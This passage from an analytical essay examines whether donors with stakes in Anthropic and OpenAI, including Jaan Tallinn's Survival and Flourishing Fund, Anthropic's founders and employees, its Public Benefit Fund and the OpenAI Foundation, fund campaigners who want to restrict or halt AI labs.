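A few enthusiastic recommenders can get a group funded even if the rest would turn it down, so the system should help controversial groups. In 2025 six recommenders worked on a main track, three on a fairness track and three on a freedom track. AI Safety Camp, which runs research projects for newcomers to the field, received $200,000, all from the freedom track. A conventional committee might have rejected it.

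Tallinn still has a lot of control, because he decides how much weight each recommender gets and can adjust the results before settling the final amounts. This probably lets him veto a grant, but the published tables do not show which amounts he changed. He also provided guidance on his priorities for the 2026 round, in which the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million. Recommenders who hope to work with him again have some reason to follow that guidance.

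Forum users have disagreed about whether this system is meant to address his conflict of interest. One commenter said that Tallinn let others choose the grants because of the conflict, but suspected that they were more biased towards the AI industry than they realised. Another, who seemed to know SFF better, thought he delegated mostly for unrelated reasons. Either way, the system limits how far his investments can influence the grants but doesn't rule it out, because he still sets the weights and makes the final adjustments.

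Some recommenders are also not entirely independent of Tallinn, because he has funded them or groups they belong to. Soares and Malo Bourgon, both on the main track in 2025, lead MIRI, which received $1,607,000 in that round. Nearly all of it came from the freedom track, so they were not mainly responsible for the grant. Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in 2024 and 2025, received an unconditional gift of $200,000 from Tallinn in 2024. These ties don't show that anyone protected Anthropic, and MIRI is among the strongest opponents of what Anthropic is building.

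The gift to Mowshowitz came through a second channel, a committee at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *Initiative Committee* explains that Tallinn and two advisers discuss ideas for grants with a few anonymous voters, who approve or reject them. The committee acts on its own ideas and does not take applications. Its listed grants for 2024 total about $16.6 million, compared with the $19 million recommended in that year's main process. Because Tallinn takes part in the discussions, the committee's choices are better evidence of his preferences than those of the main process.

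### What the pause groups received

PauseAI US got some money from SFF, but less than it expected. In November 2024 the group appealed for donations because it had only enough money to last until the end of the year. Elmore wrote that it had received several speculation grants, which SFF makes before a round, and then nothing in the main round, but she did not give the amounts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists speculation grants of $20,000 or less in total for most of the groups that received them, so the total for PauseAI US was probably modest.

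The table shows what SFF recommended in its 2024 and 2025 rounds for PauseAI US, ControlAI and several other groups that criticise the labs or advocate stricter rules. It leaves out speculation grants to groups that received no final recommendation.

| Group | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | None listed | None listed |
| ControlAI | None listed | None listed |
| MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
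| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | $288,000 | None listed |
| Encode | $50,000 | $516,000 |
| AI Lab Watch | None listed | $371,000 |

The largest grants went to groups that research, lobby or persuade, and none went to a group known mainly for protests. MIRI comes closest to a pause campaign, because it argues for an international halt to superintelligence development. But MIRI had to raise matching donations from others to receive $1,392,000 of its 2025 grant. The Initiative Committee gave the AI Policy Institute $300,000 in 2024. PauseAI US and ControlAI do not appear on the committee's list for that year.

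PauseAI US's absence from the committee's grants is more significant than its absence from the main rounds. Groups can't apply to the committee, so a weak application or a missed deadline can't explain it. If Tallinn had badly wanted to fund protests, he could have suggested it there. But the voters may have rejected the idea, and he has said that SFF's website lists only about half of his philanthropy.

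The Future of Life Institute has supported PauseAI US more visibly. The institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a recommended grant of $200,000, nearly half of the group's $440,000 annual budget, to raise public awareness and involve communities. The institute published the grant on 12 May 2026, but Elmore had already named the institute as a funder in late 2025, so it had either made an earlier grant or decided on this one some time before publishing it.

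The Future of Life Institute has paid for other efforts to influence the public. Its *2025 Grants* includes film and television about AI risk, a faith-based initiative in Utah and a project on AI and the family. Under *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, it funded work to mobilise trade unions in Germany and Greece. These projects could build public support for strict laws, but as described they do not target a particular lab.

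The Future of Life Institute's grants are weaker evidence about Tallinn than SFF's, because he helped found the institute, which is different from paying for its grants. They do show that he has not distanced himself from a group that publicly opposes the race to build advanced AI. The institute's *FLI 2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes an assessment in which no major AI company could demonstrate quantitative safety guarantees, a criticism that includes Anthropic.

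### Whether any of the money reached campaigns against Anthropic

PauseAI US has protested outside the offices of AI companies. In its November 2024 appeal, the group named Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as targets, and seems to have advertised a protest at Anthropic for the 22nd of that month. It also said it hoped to act as a plaintiff in lawsuits against AI companies. The group had already received its speculation grants from SFF. Because the grants were for general running costs, a little of Tallinn's money probably supported a protest against a company he partly owned.

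AI Lab Watch, which rates frontier labs on their safety practices, is a clearer example of funding a critic, though not a protest. Its creator, Zach Stein-Perlman, also wrote the 2024 post questioning whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had any real power. SFF recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch the following year, so criticising Anthropic by name did not prevent him from getting a large grant for a small project. But unlike pause campaigners, who want the labs to stop, he wanted them to behave better, and Anthropic could answer much of his criticism by improving its policies.

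Neither example is a large grant for a campaign aimed mainly at Anthropic, and SFF's 2024 and 2025 lists do not seem to include one. Tallinn's shares could explain this, but so could a lack of applicants, since most pause campaigns oppose all the frontier labs. Industry-wide campaigns are a better test of a financial motive, and Tallinn funded groups that want to restrict every lab, including Anthropic, where he probably had billions of dollars at stake.

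The timing also counts against the financial explanation. Anthropic's valuation roughly tripled between March and September 2025, so a donor protecting his shares should have become more cautious. Instead, SFF's support for MIRI, the AI Policy Institute and Encode grew much faster than the round as a whole, which rose from $19 million to $34 million. However, these are only three groups, and the increase may reflect the recommenders' opinions more than Tallinn's, since the panel changed somewhat between the two rounds.

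SFF gave PauseAI US nothing in the 2024 round, even though the money came from a donor who had publicly called for limits on AI and a few enthusiastic recommenders could have been enough. If those recommenders owned no shares in Anthropic, they probably turned the group down because they doubted its methods or preferred other applicants. Open Philanthropy's staff could have had the same doubts. This doesn't clear Open Philanthropy, since people can share a mistaken attitude to the industry without owning any of it, but it makes shares less necessary to explain the missing grants.

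Tallinn may also be an unusual donor. He was convinced of the danger before he invested, he delegates most grant decisions, and he has been willing to support ideas that respectable people found strange. His giving shows that a donor with a large stake in Anthropic can still fund people who want to halt its work, but it doesn't rule out that the shares affected how much he gave them. A less committed donor with the same shares might behave very differently.

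Tallinn has given the illiquidity of his wealth as one reason why SFF's rounds weren't larger, but Anthropic's listing will weaken that explanation. ControlAI's proposal, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, asks for more than SFF distributed in its whole 2025 round. The money would fund a campaign to prohibit artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. As one reader complained, the 10% estimate is mostly gut feeling, and Tallinn could reasonably reject the proposal for that reason. But once he can sell his Anthropic shares, he will probably be able to pay for the campaign many times over, and a shortage of cash will no longer explain a refusal.

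## Anthropic's founders and employees as donors

Over the next year, Anthropic's listing will make it easier for the company's seven founders and thousands of its employees to turn their shares into grants, as it will for early investors like Tallinn. The founders and employees have promised charity about $190 billion of stock at late November prices, including the shares Anthropic adds to employees' gifts. This is roughly 25 times the estimated value of the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away. They also have a stronger conflict of interest than any outside investor, because a campaign that stopped Anthropic would threaten their jobs as well as their shares.

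### What the founders have promised

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the pledge in an essay in January 2026, and the company repeated it that October in its securities filing before going public. Together the founders own about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83, and about $118 billion at $87.64, the closing price on 23 November 2026.

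The founders can change their minds. Canelakes reports that in the filing Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not decided when they will give, how much or to whom. A founder could also keep the pledge by moving shares into a private foundation or a donor-advised fund, then take years to choose any grants. One forum user has proposed finding a way to make the pledges legally binding, but called it a sensitive subject. The founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

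Anthropic's founders would keep control of the company even if they gave away nearly all their shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held by a company the founders own, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The main exception is that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Sataua reports that each founder keeps a say in how the special share votes as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. In 2024, when a reader asked Karnofsky whether he and his wife, Daniela Amodei, would reduce their conflict of interest, he mentioned the voting rights attached to her shares. Those rights are now a much weaker reason to keep the shares, because she could give away 98% of her stake and still help to control the company.

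The founders' statements about their giving have little to do with campaigns against labs. In his essay, Dario Amodei was concerned with inequality and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society." According to the Associated Press, the US Treasury secretary has said that at least one founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Few people would expect the founders to fund protests against their own company. Employees' giving is a better test of whether Anthropic's wealth will reach its critics, because there are many more employees than founders and most have much less say in how the company is run.

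### How employees' shares reach charitable accounts

Employees who join Anthropic's donation programme pledge some of their shares to charity, and the company adds more. According to Canelakes, it gives three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for each share pledged by a newer employee. About half of the staff take part. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, such as Daffy, so employees can give their shares first and recommend nonprofits later.

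The match changes who loses when the share price falls. Suppose a longer-serving employee has $2 million in shares and gives half to a charitable account. Anthropic adds $3 million, so the account holds $4 million. If the price then falls by 10%, the employee loses $100,000 instead of the $200,000 they would have lost without the gift, but the account loses $400,000. The scheme weakens the employee's personal reason to protect Anthropic and gives them a larger charitable one. The charitable reason would disappear if the account sold its shares and put the money into something else.

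Anthropic makes its matching gifts in Class N shares, which have the same financial value as ordinary shares but generally carry no vote. A charity that kept them could not use them to vote against the company's management.

The news site TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion. On those figures, about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualified for the three-for-one match and so came from longer-serving employees. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. So the people closest to AI safety groups will probably direct most of this money, even if newer colleagues outnumber them.

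The table converts these estimates into shares and values them at two later prices. It includes the Public Benefit Fund, which belongs to Anthropic itself.

| Source of the shares | Shares | Value at the $83 listing price | Value at $87.64 (23 November 2026) | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1.35 billion | $112 billion | $118 billion | Each founder |
| Employees' pledges | about 0.24 billion | $20 billion | $21 billion | Each employee, by recommendation |
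| Company match | about 0.56 billion | $46 billion | $49 billion | The same employees |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | $70 billion | $74 billion | Anthropic |

That totals about three billion shares, or roughly a sixth of the company. Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, about 3% of Anthropic. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had given prospective investors an early look at this cost, as a large accounting expense.

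### What they have given so far

Very little of this money has reached a working charity. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and donor-advised funds have no deadline for spending what they hold. Some employees got cash earlier, when Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026.

Political gifts are the easiest to trace, since US law requires campaigns to report them. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that by March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians. Two of the politicians, Alex Bores of New York and Scott Wiener of California, had become favourites of people who want stricter AI laws.

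These donations are a partial counterexample to the idea that employees will only fund what suits Anthropic, because the laws would bind Anthropic too. But Anthropic also supports some regulation, so an employee who backs a pro-regulation candidate isn't necessarily defying the company. A gift to PauseAI US, or to a lawsuit against Anthropic, would be a much clearer counterexample. No current employee seems to have announced one, although a gift from a donor-advised fund could easily have gone unnoticed. The best-known dissenter, Jacob Coxon, quit before he spoke at the protest on the day of the listing, where he contributed his name and time.

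The prospect of the money has already changed what other donors do. When Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, it said it expected much more funding for such work in future. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, had similarly argued in December 2025 that if donations are about to increase greatly, a dollar given before the increase does more good than one given afterwards.

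### Where observers expect the money to go

Transformer predicted in March 2026 that the main beneficiaries within AI safety would be nonprofits whose work makes Anthropic look responsible, such as those that test models, do alignment research or design practical rules. It thought PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable, another critical group, were unlikely to receive much, as were groups at the opposite extreme that want AI development to go ahead with little regulation.

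Transformer has an interest in the subject. The article disclosed that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which hopes to advise some of these new donors. Its publisher is the Tarbell Center, which Bass later accused of depending on Anthropic's wealth. The article is weak evidence against Bass, since it discussed the dangers of Anthropic money at length. However, its forecast about PauseAI rested partly on Elmore's accusation against Coefficient, and that accusation doesn't show what Anthropic's employees will do.

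Anthropic's own plans give the forecast better support. In February 2026 the company updated its Responsible Scaling Policy to recommend that leading AI developers have independent bodies review their safety claims. The reviewers were to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led work on the update, wrote on LessWrong that many Anthropic employees are part of the AI safety community socially and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might become the reviewers.

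His remark points to a weakness in the policy. A reviewer with no Anthropic shares and no contract with the company can still depend on gifts from people whose wealth rises when a review goes well. This could happen without Anthropic arranging it or even wanting it. METR, one of the best-known candidates for reviewer, limits donations from people at AI companies, but several other AI safety nonprofits have no published rule on gifts from lab employees.

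In the same post, Karnofsky argued for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. A critic can call this motivated reasoning, since this approach would also protect his family's shares. But he held this belief before the shares gained most of their value. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, which he then led, was already trying to reduce risk by working with a lab.

### How donors could agree without instructions

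Soon after Transformer's article appeared, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Anthropic's wealth could weaken the groups meant to oversee the company without anybody planning it. In the writer's account, effective altruism made AI safety one of its main causes, which led people in the movement to take jobs at AI companies, some of which became extremely valuable. The employees now give their wealth away with help from advisers from the same movement, and some of it goes to organisations that evaluate their employer.

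These donors can end up avoiding the same groups without being told to, because they hear the same news, have many of the same friends, own shares in the same company and consult the same few advisers. If most of them independently prefer groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic continuing to operate, groups that want it to stop will receive less money. A commenter added that the process begins before they are hired, because people who join Anthropic already tend to think that building frontier AI can be justified.

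The writer compared this to a drug company that pays for the institute evaluating its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest, the institute is less able to report that a drug doesn't work. On this view, the harm is done once an overseer depends too much on its funder to publish a damaging finding, even if there is nothing damaging to find. The comparison closely fits groups that test Anthropic's models, but it fits protest groups less well because they have never had much industry money to lose.

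The advisers are probably the most important part of the argument. Another forum post that spring estimated that between 30 and 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. Coefficient's technical safety team had three people investigating grants at the end of 2025, and it gave more than $140 million that year. Busy engineers with new fortunes will need advice, and much of it will come from this small group. If so, even employees with very different opinions could end up funding the same organisations. Coefficient has recognised this danger and asked for other funders to "correct our blind spots."

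Other evidence for a shared outlook is weaker than it looks. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI lab combined. But 30 people is well under 1% of the 5,300 employees Anthropic had by the time of the listing.

The writer expected objections to the idea that employees would act as a bloc, and answered that the argument needed only enough agreement to shape the field. That is reasonable for large evaluation groups, but for small campaigns the argument would need near-unanimity. If half of the 5,300 employees take part in the donation programme, the pledged and matched shares average about $26 million per participant at the 23 November price. PauseAI US's annual budget of $440,000 is less than 2% of that. Early employees have far more than the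 average and recent hires far less, but there must still be hundreds of people who could each fund the group alone.

One sympathetic employee could therefore transform PauseAI US. If no employee has given it a substantial amount within a few years of the shares becoming saleable, that will be strong evidence that the donors do think alike. It won't show whether they didn't give because of their shares, their friends or a shared belief that protests don't work.

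### The forum writer's predictions

The writer also made three predictions for the next five years so that readers could check the argument. The first was that money from Anthropic shares would grow to more than 40% of all funding for AI safety nonprofits. The second was that funding for organisations calling for binding limits on frontier AI would grow more slowly than average. The third was that METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluation groups closer to Anthropic, unless METR found substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

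Less than a year has passed and most of the shares are still locked up, so it is too early to judge any of the predictions. The first will probably come true. If all other donors gave AI safety $500 million a year, a round number used only for illustration, Anthropic money would pass 40% of the total once it reached $333 million a year, or about 0.5% of the employees' pledged and matched shares.

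The prediction that Anthropic shares will fund AI safety work may already be partly true. By one estimate from early 2025, more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and nearly half of that foundation's assets could now be Anthropic shares if it holds the stake that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna used to own. But the prediction is a poor test of the argument that such stakes soften campaigns against the labs, because it would be just as true if the money went to Anthropic's fiercest critics. For example, Jaan Tallinn's grants to MIRI would count towards it if he paid for them by selling Anthropic shares.

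The second prediction is a better test, but the early evidence is mixed. MIRI, the AI Policy Institute and Encode all received much more from SFF in 2025 than in 2024, although that was before the writer made the prediction. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended $200,000 for PauseAI US. Anthropic itself made the year's largest gifts to a group that wants binding AI rules, giving $40 million to Public First Action. That group promotes safeguards Anthropic supports, so the prediction should have separated groups that seek limits Anthropic favours from groups that seek limits it opposes. Only slow growth among the second set of groups would support the argument.

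METR's budget is also hard to interpret because METR declines some of the money in question. If METR grows more slowly than its rivals, the reason could be its own rules rather than donors' preferences.

The writer promised to admit being wrong if, after five years, more than half of AI safety funding came from outside the industry and the groups it funded had produced findings that led to binding constraints on Anthropic. Several states have recently passed laws requiring AI developers to be more transparent, but Anthropic supported these laws, so they are at best weak evidence that outside scrutiny can constrain the company against its wishes.

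### Disagreement inside the company and gifts to other causes

Anthropic's employees don't all agree with one another or with their managers. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to stay focused on safety as it grew, and Coxon's resignation in September 2026 showed how far one researcher's views had moved from the company's. Thousands of donors are also harder to influence than a single couple or foundation. If even a few dozen come to believe Anthropic is dangerous, they could fund a great deal of opposition.

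But people who disagree strongly with a company often leave it, and those who stay have some reason to give discreetly. Former employees who still own shares may therefore be the best group to check for counterexamples, since they have the same financial interest as their old colleagues but no job to protect. If they fund critics and current employees don't, access and friendship will look more important than money. If neither group does, shared beliefs or the shares themselves would be more plausible explanations.

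Another reply is that much of the money will go to causes unrelated to AI. Many Anthropic donors sympathise with effective altruism, whose most popular charities distribute malaria nets, medicines and vitamins. Some will give through GiveWell or Coefficient. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow. Wild Animal Initiative funds research on the welfare of wild animals, and its director has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees. He told the Associated Press that he expected quite a lot of new support for animal causes.

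This is a good argument against the view that the donation programme is mainly a way to buy influence. It is weaker reassurance about the independence of AI safety groups, because the pool is so large compared with the field. If employees gave 95% of their charitable shares to global health and animal welfare, the remaining 5% would still be worth about $3.5 billion.

### The Public Benefit Fund

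Anthropic itself is also becoming a large donor. In October 2026 it announced it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. According to the securities filing, it contributed 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at the 23 November price. That is more than nine times what Good Ventures had in June 2024.

The board may also add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, in which case the first addition could come at $124.50 a share. At that price the original shares would be worth $105 billion and another 2% about $42 billion, so a 42% rise in the share price from the 23 November close could double the fund's value. This ties the fund's giving more closely to Anthropic's success than an ordinary shareholding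 would.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this makes it easier to switch between different kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups. The company's main example was helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. As a company, the fund also doesn't have to file the public tax return that a private foundation must file. Anthropic has promised to say more about how it will govern the fund but has not said when the fund will start giving.

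Until it does, Anthropic's board is the best guide to who controls the money. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven board seats as of 7 October 2026, eleven days before the announcement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust was entitled to fill four, but one of those was vacant. The trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors, and shareholders had chosen the other three, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie.

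Since the listing, the founders' special share has given them most of the votes on the board seats that the trust does not fill. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, which makes them the most independent check on the fund, but they choose directors and do not choose the fund's grants. A nonprofit that took money from the fund would be taking it directly from Anthropic, without a donor-advised fund or separate foundation in between.

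Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. This should stop the fund from paying for campaigns for laws that help Anthropic, and it also prevents the fund from paying anyone to lobby for a pause. The ban does not obviously cover protests and lawsuits, but a company is unlikely to pay for either against itself.

### Anthropic's political spending

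The ban on political giving applies only to the fund, and Anthropic spends other money on politics. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic said that opponents of regulation had vast resources, while there were few organised efforts to mobilise people on the other side. It gave the group another $20 million in July.

Anthropic (2026) stated that Public First Action could use both gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. However, Transformer reported that the group also backs candidates, including Bores. A large gift for education can free other money for elections, so the restriction limits how the group spends Anthropic's money more than it limits the group's overall activity.

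Anthropic's employees can also support candidates through a political action committee, a fund that donates to election campaigns, which the company set up in April. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions, up to a legal limit of $5,000 each a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The committee planned to give to both Republicans and Democrats.

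The gifts to Public First Action complicate the idea that owning a lab makes people oppose regulation. When Anthropic announced the second gift, it argued that transparency rules were no longer enough and that governments should be able to check companies' safety claims, fine the companies, and slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Such powers could badly hurt Anthropic's business, but they could hurt less careful competitors more. Anthropic also designed the proposal itself, so it could leave out anything it found unacceptable.

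Anthropic's $40 million is about 90 times PauseAI US's annual budget. Even if no donor turned down a protest group because of Anthropic shares, lawmakers would hear far more about regulation Anthropic can accept than about a halt.

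## The OpenAI Foundation: a donor whose endowment is one lab

The OpenAI Foundation is harder to separate from a lab than any other AI safety donor. It controls OpenAI by appointing the company's board, whereas Anthropic owns its Public Benefit Fund. The charity also owns about a quarter of OpenAI's shares and has almost no other assets.

### The stake and the power to appoint the board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which received a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017, and set up a for-profit business in 2019. It finished reorganising both on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also serve a stated public purpose (Bret Taylor, *Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the company's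 valuation reaches a certain milestone, which gives it an extra reason to want the valuation to rise.

By the end of 2025 the stake was worth about $167 billion, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total is about 21 times what Good Ventures had in June 2024. Investors valued OpenAI more highly during 2026, so the stake has almost certainly gained value since, and one estimate from that year put it at about $180 billion. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) still gave $130 billion in October 2026, but this seems to be the old figure from the restructuring.

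Critics said 26% was too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI pointed to the extra shares the foundation could earn.

The foundation controls the company through special governance rights, regardless of the size of its stake. It can appoint every director and replace them at any time. Its safety and security committee can stop the company from releasing a model. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that followed the restructuring, noted that only the foundation can appoint directors, but others can also dismiss them.

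### Nine directors on both boards

By September 2026 the foundation had eleven directors, and nine of them were also voting members of the company's board. Taylor chairs both boards, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, sits on both. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) also lists Adam D'Angelo, the only director left from the board that briefly dismissed Altman in 2023, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who used to run the Gates Foundation. The foundation added two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in July 2026.

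Altman has no shares in OpenAI, according to Inside Philanthropy, but a campaign against the company would still target his own work. The same applies, less strongly, to the other eight, who would be judging a campaign against decisions they had helped make.

The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026. Both attend the company's board meetings but have no vote. Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021. He was also an early member of Anthropic's trust and is a former housemate of Karnofsky.

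In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 15% over the next three years. He also wrote that he owned no OpenAI shares.

Some readers doubted that Christiano could stay so frank. One commenter, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that the affiliation had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave with little integrity. When asked, Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard version of the agreement that had barred departing employees from disparaging OpenAI, and that he had never addressed it publicly. Another reader thought that being a director had probably softened his statement, although it was still starker than his earlier writing. If so, a board seat can restrain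 a critic even when he has no money at stake.

### What the foundation has promised and paid

The foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for what it calls AI resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand the risks of AI. It has set no deadline. In March 2026 it also set a goal of spending at least $1 billion, including grants, over the following year.

The nonprofit made $7.6 million in grants in 2024, according to OpenAI's tax return, and about $41 million in 2025. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of that, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). At that rate of approval, the foundation would need about 17 years to keep its $25 billion promise, even if all of the money counted towards it.

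| Date | Programme | Sum | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | People-First AI Fund | $40.5 million | 208 community groups, including PICO California |
| April 2026 | AI for Alzheimer's | $100 million | Researchers working on the disease |
| Spring 2026 | Jobs and the economy | $250 million (initial commitment) | Not named at launch |
| June 2026 | People-First AI Fund | $9.5 million | Groups using AI in their work |
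| June 2026 | AI resilience | More than $130 million (being finalised) | Not named at launch |
| September 2026 | Public Data for Health | More than $125 million | Nonprofits and universities, including OpenADMET |
| October 2026 | People-First AI Fund | $50 million | 163 nonprofits |
| October 2026 | City services | $50 million (joint programme) | Cities chosen with the Rockefeller Foundation |

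Most of this money goes to work that has nothing to do with restraining AI labs. OpenADMET, for example, will create public data for predicting how the body absorbs potential drugs (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). Some of the grants may also increase demand for AI. The Rockefeller Foundation partnership invites cities to propose uses of frontier AI in public services (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026), and the People-First fund pays nonprofits to explore the technology. But the OpenAI Foundation says in *Supporting Communities* (2026) that those nonprofits can use any company's product or none, so the fund is not simply a way to find customers for OpenAI.

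### Money for AI safety

A critic of the labs would be most likely to get money from the AI resilience programme, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In June 2026, Zaremba announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The foundation promised to publish details soon, but none of the announcements on its news page that autumn was about the recipients. Its tax return for 2026 should list most of the American recipients, but if it takes as long to appear as the last one did, their names may not be public until late 2027.

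Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the programme, co-founded OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation says its money for model safety will support independent tests, industry standards and basic research. Labs generally welcome such work, and the groups that do it aren't trying to stop OpenAI.

Zaremba compares AI to electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, independent testing bodies and national codes. He says early accidents caused public panic and that cities debated abandoning electricity. His programme would fund equivalents for AI of the testing bodies and codes. None of its four areas would obviously fund people who raise the alarm about AI, though alarm may have helped produce the electrical codes.

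Grantees may also come to depend on OpenAI for more than money. The OpenAI Foundation has advertised a job managing its partnership with the company, including access to models and computing power. A safety group that needs the company's models for its research has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, whatever its grant agreement allows.

A few smaller grants for safety research have named recipients. Business Today (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy administers the grant, which puts some distance between OpenAI and the researchers. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons* lists $950,000 each for the University of California, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, for research on controlling AI systems far more capable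 than people. It dates both grants to 2025, but community groups received $40.5 million of that year's $41 million total, which leaves only about $500,000, so one or both grants may belong to another year.

OpenAI also started a $2 million programme in late 2025 for research on the harms of AI. Some critics called it "grantwashing", because small grants could give researchers a conflict of interest while leaving the largest risks unexamined. OpenAI would find it hard to meet this objection by offering larger grants, because those would make the researchers more dependent on it.

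### A grant to one of its critics

At least one recipient has campaigned to change how OpenAI is run. PICO California, a network of religious and community organisers, belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 groups that formed when the company considered ending nonprofit control. The foundation still awarded PICO California $450,000, more than twice the average grant in that round, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

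PICO's executive director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for US charities. PICO could spend the money as it liked and planned to stay active in the coalition. This is good evidence that the foundation does not make every grantee promise to keep quiet.

The grant is much weaker evidence that the foundation would fund an adversarial campaign. McKellar wanted the foundation to expand its grantmaking, a demand its directors can easily accept. The coalition wants OpenAI's charitable assets to serve the public and isn't asking the company to stop building AI. The foundation also made the grant after the restructuring, which PICO could no longer prevent. No recipient appears to be suing OpenAI or campaigning mainly to halt its work, though the unnamed recipients of resilience grants could include an exception.

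During its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent legal demands for internal communications to several nonprofits, including other coalition members such as the San Francisco Foundation. A nonprofit deciding whether to criticise OpenAI can therefore see that one critic received a grant and others received subpoenas.

### What nonprofit leaders object to

Many nonprofit leaders think the foundation is too close to the company to act as a charity should. Orson Aguilar, a leader of Eyes on OpenAI, asked whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, called it a glorified corporate social responsibility programme, no matter how much it spends.

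Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation compared the restructuring with the conversion of nonprofit health insurers in California into for-profit companies in the 1990s. The state made the insurers preserve their charitable assets, which went to new foundations that the insurers did not run. A similarly independent OpenAI charity would have given OpenAI's critics an independent funder, but they would have lost a possible check on the company, because the charity could not have ordered it to delay a model.

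Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the OpenAI Foundation's initial $40.5 million in grants embarrassingly small. Most private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity. In its defense, it received its stake only in October 2025 and can't easily sell shares in a company that isn't yet listed. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and this defense will be weaker once the shares trade publicly.

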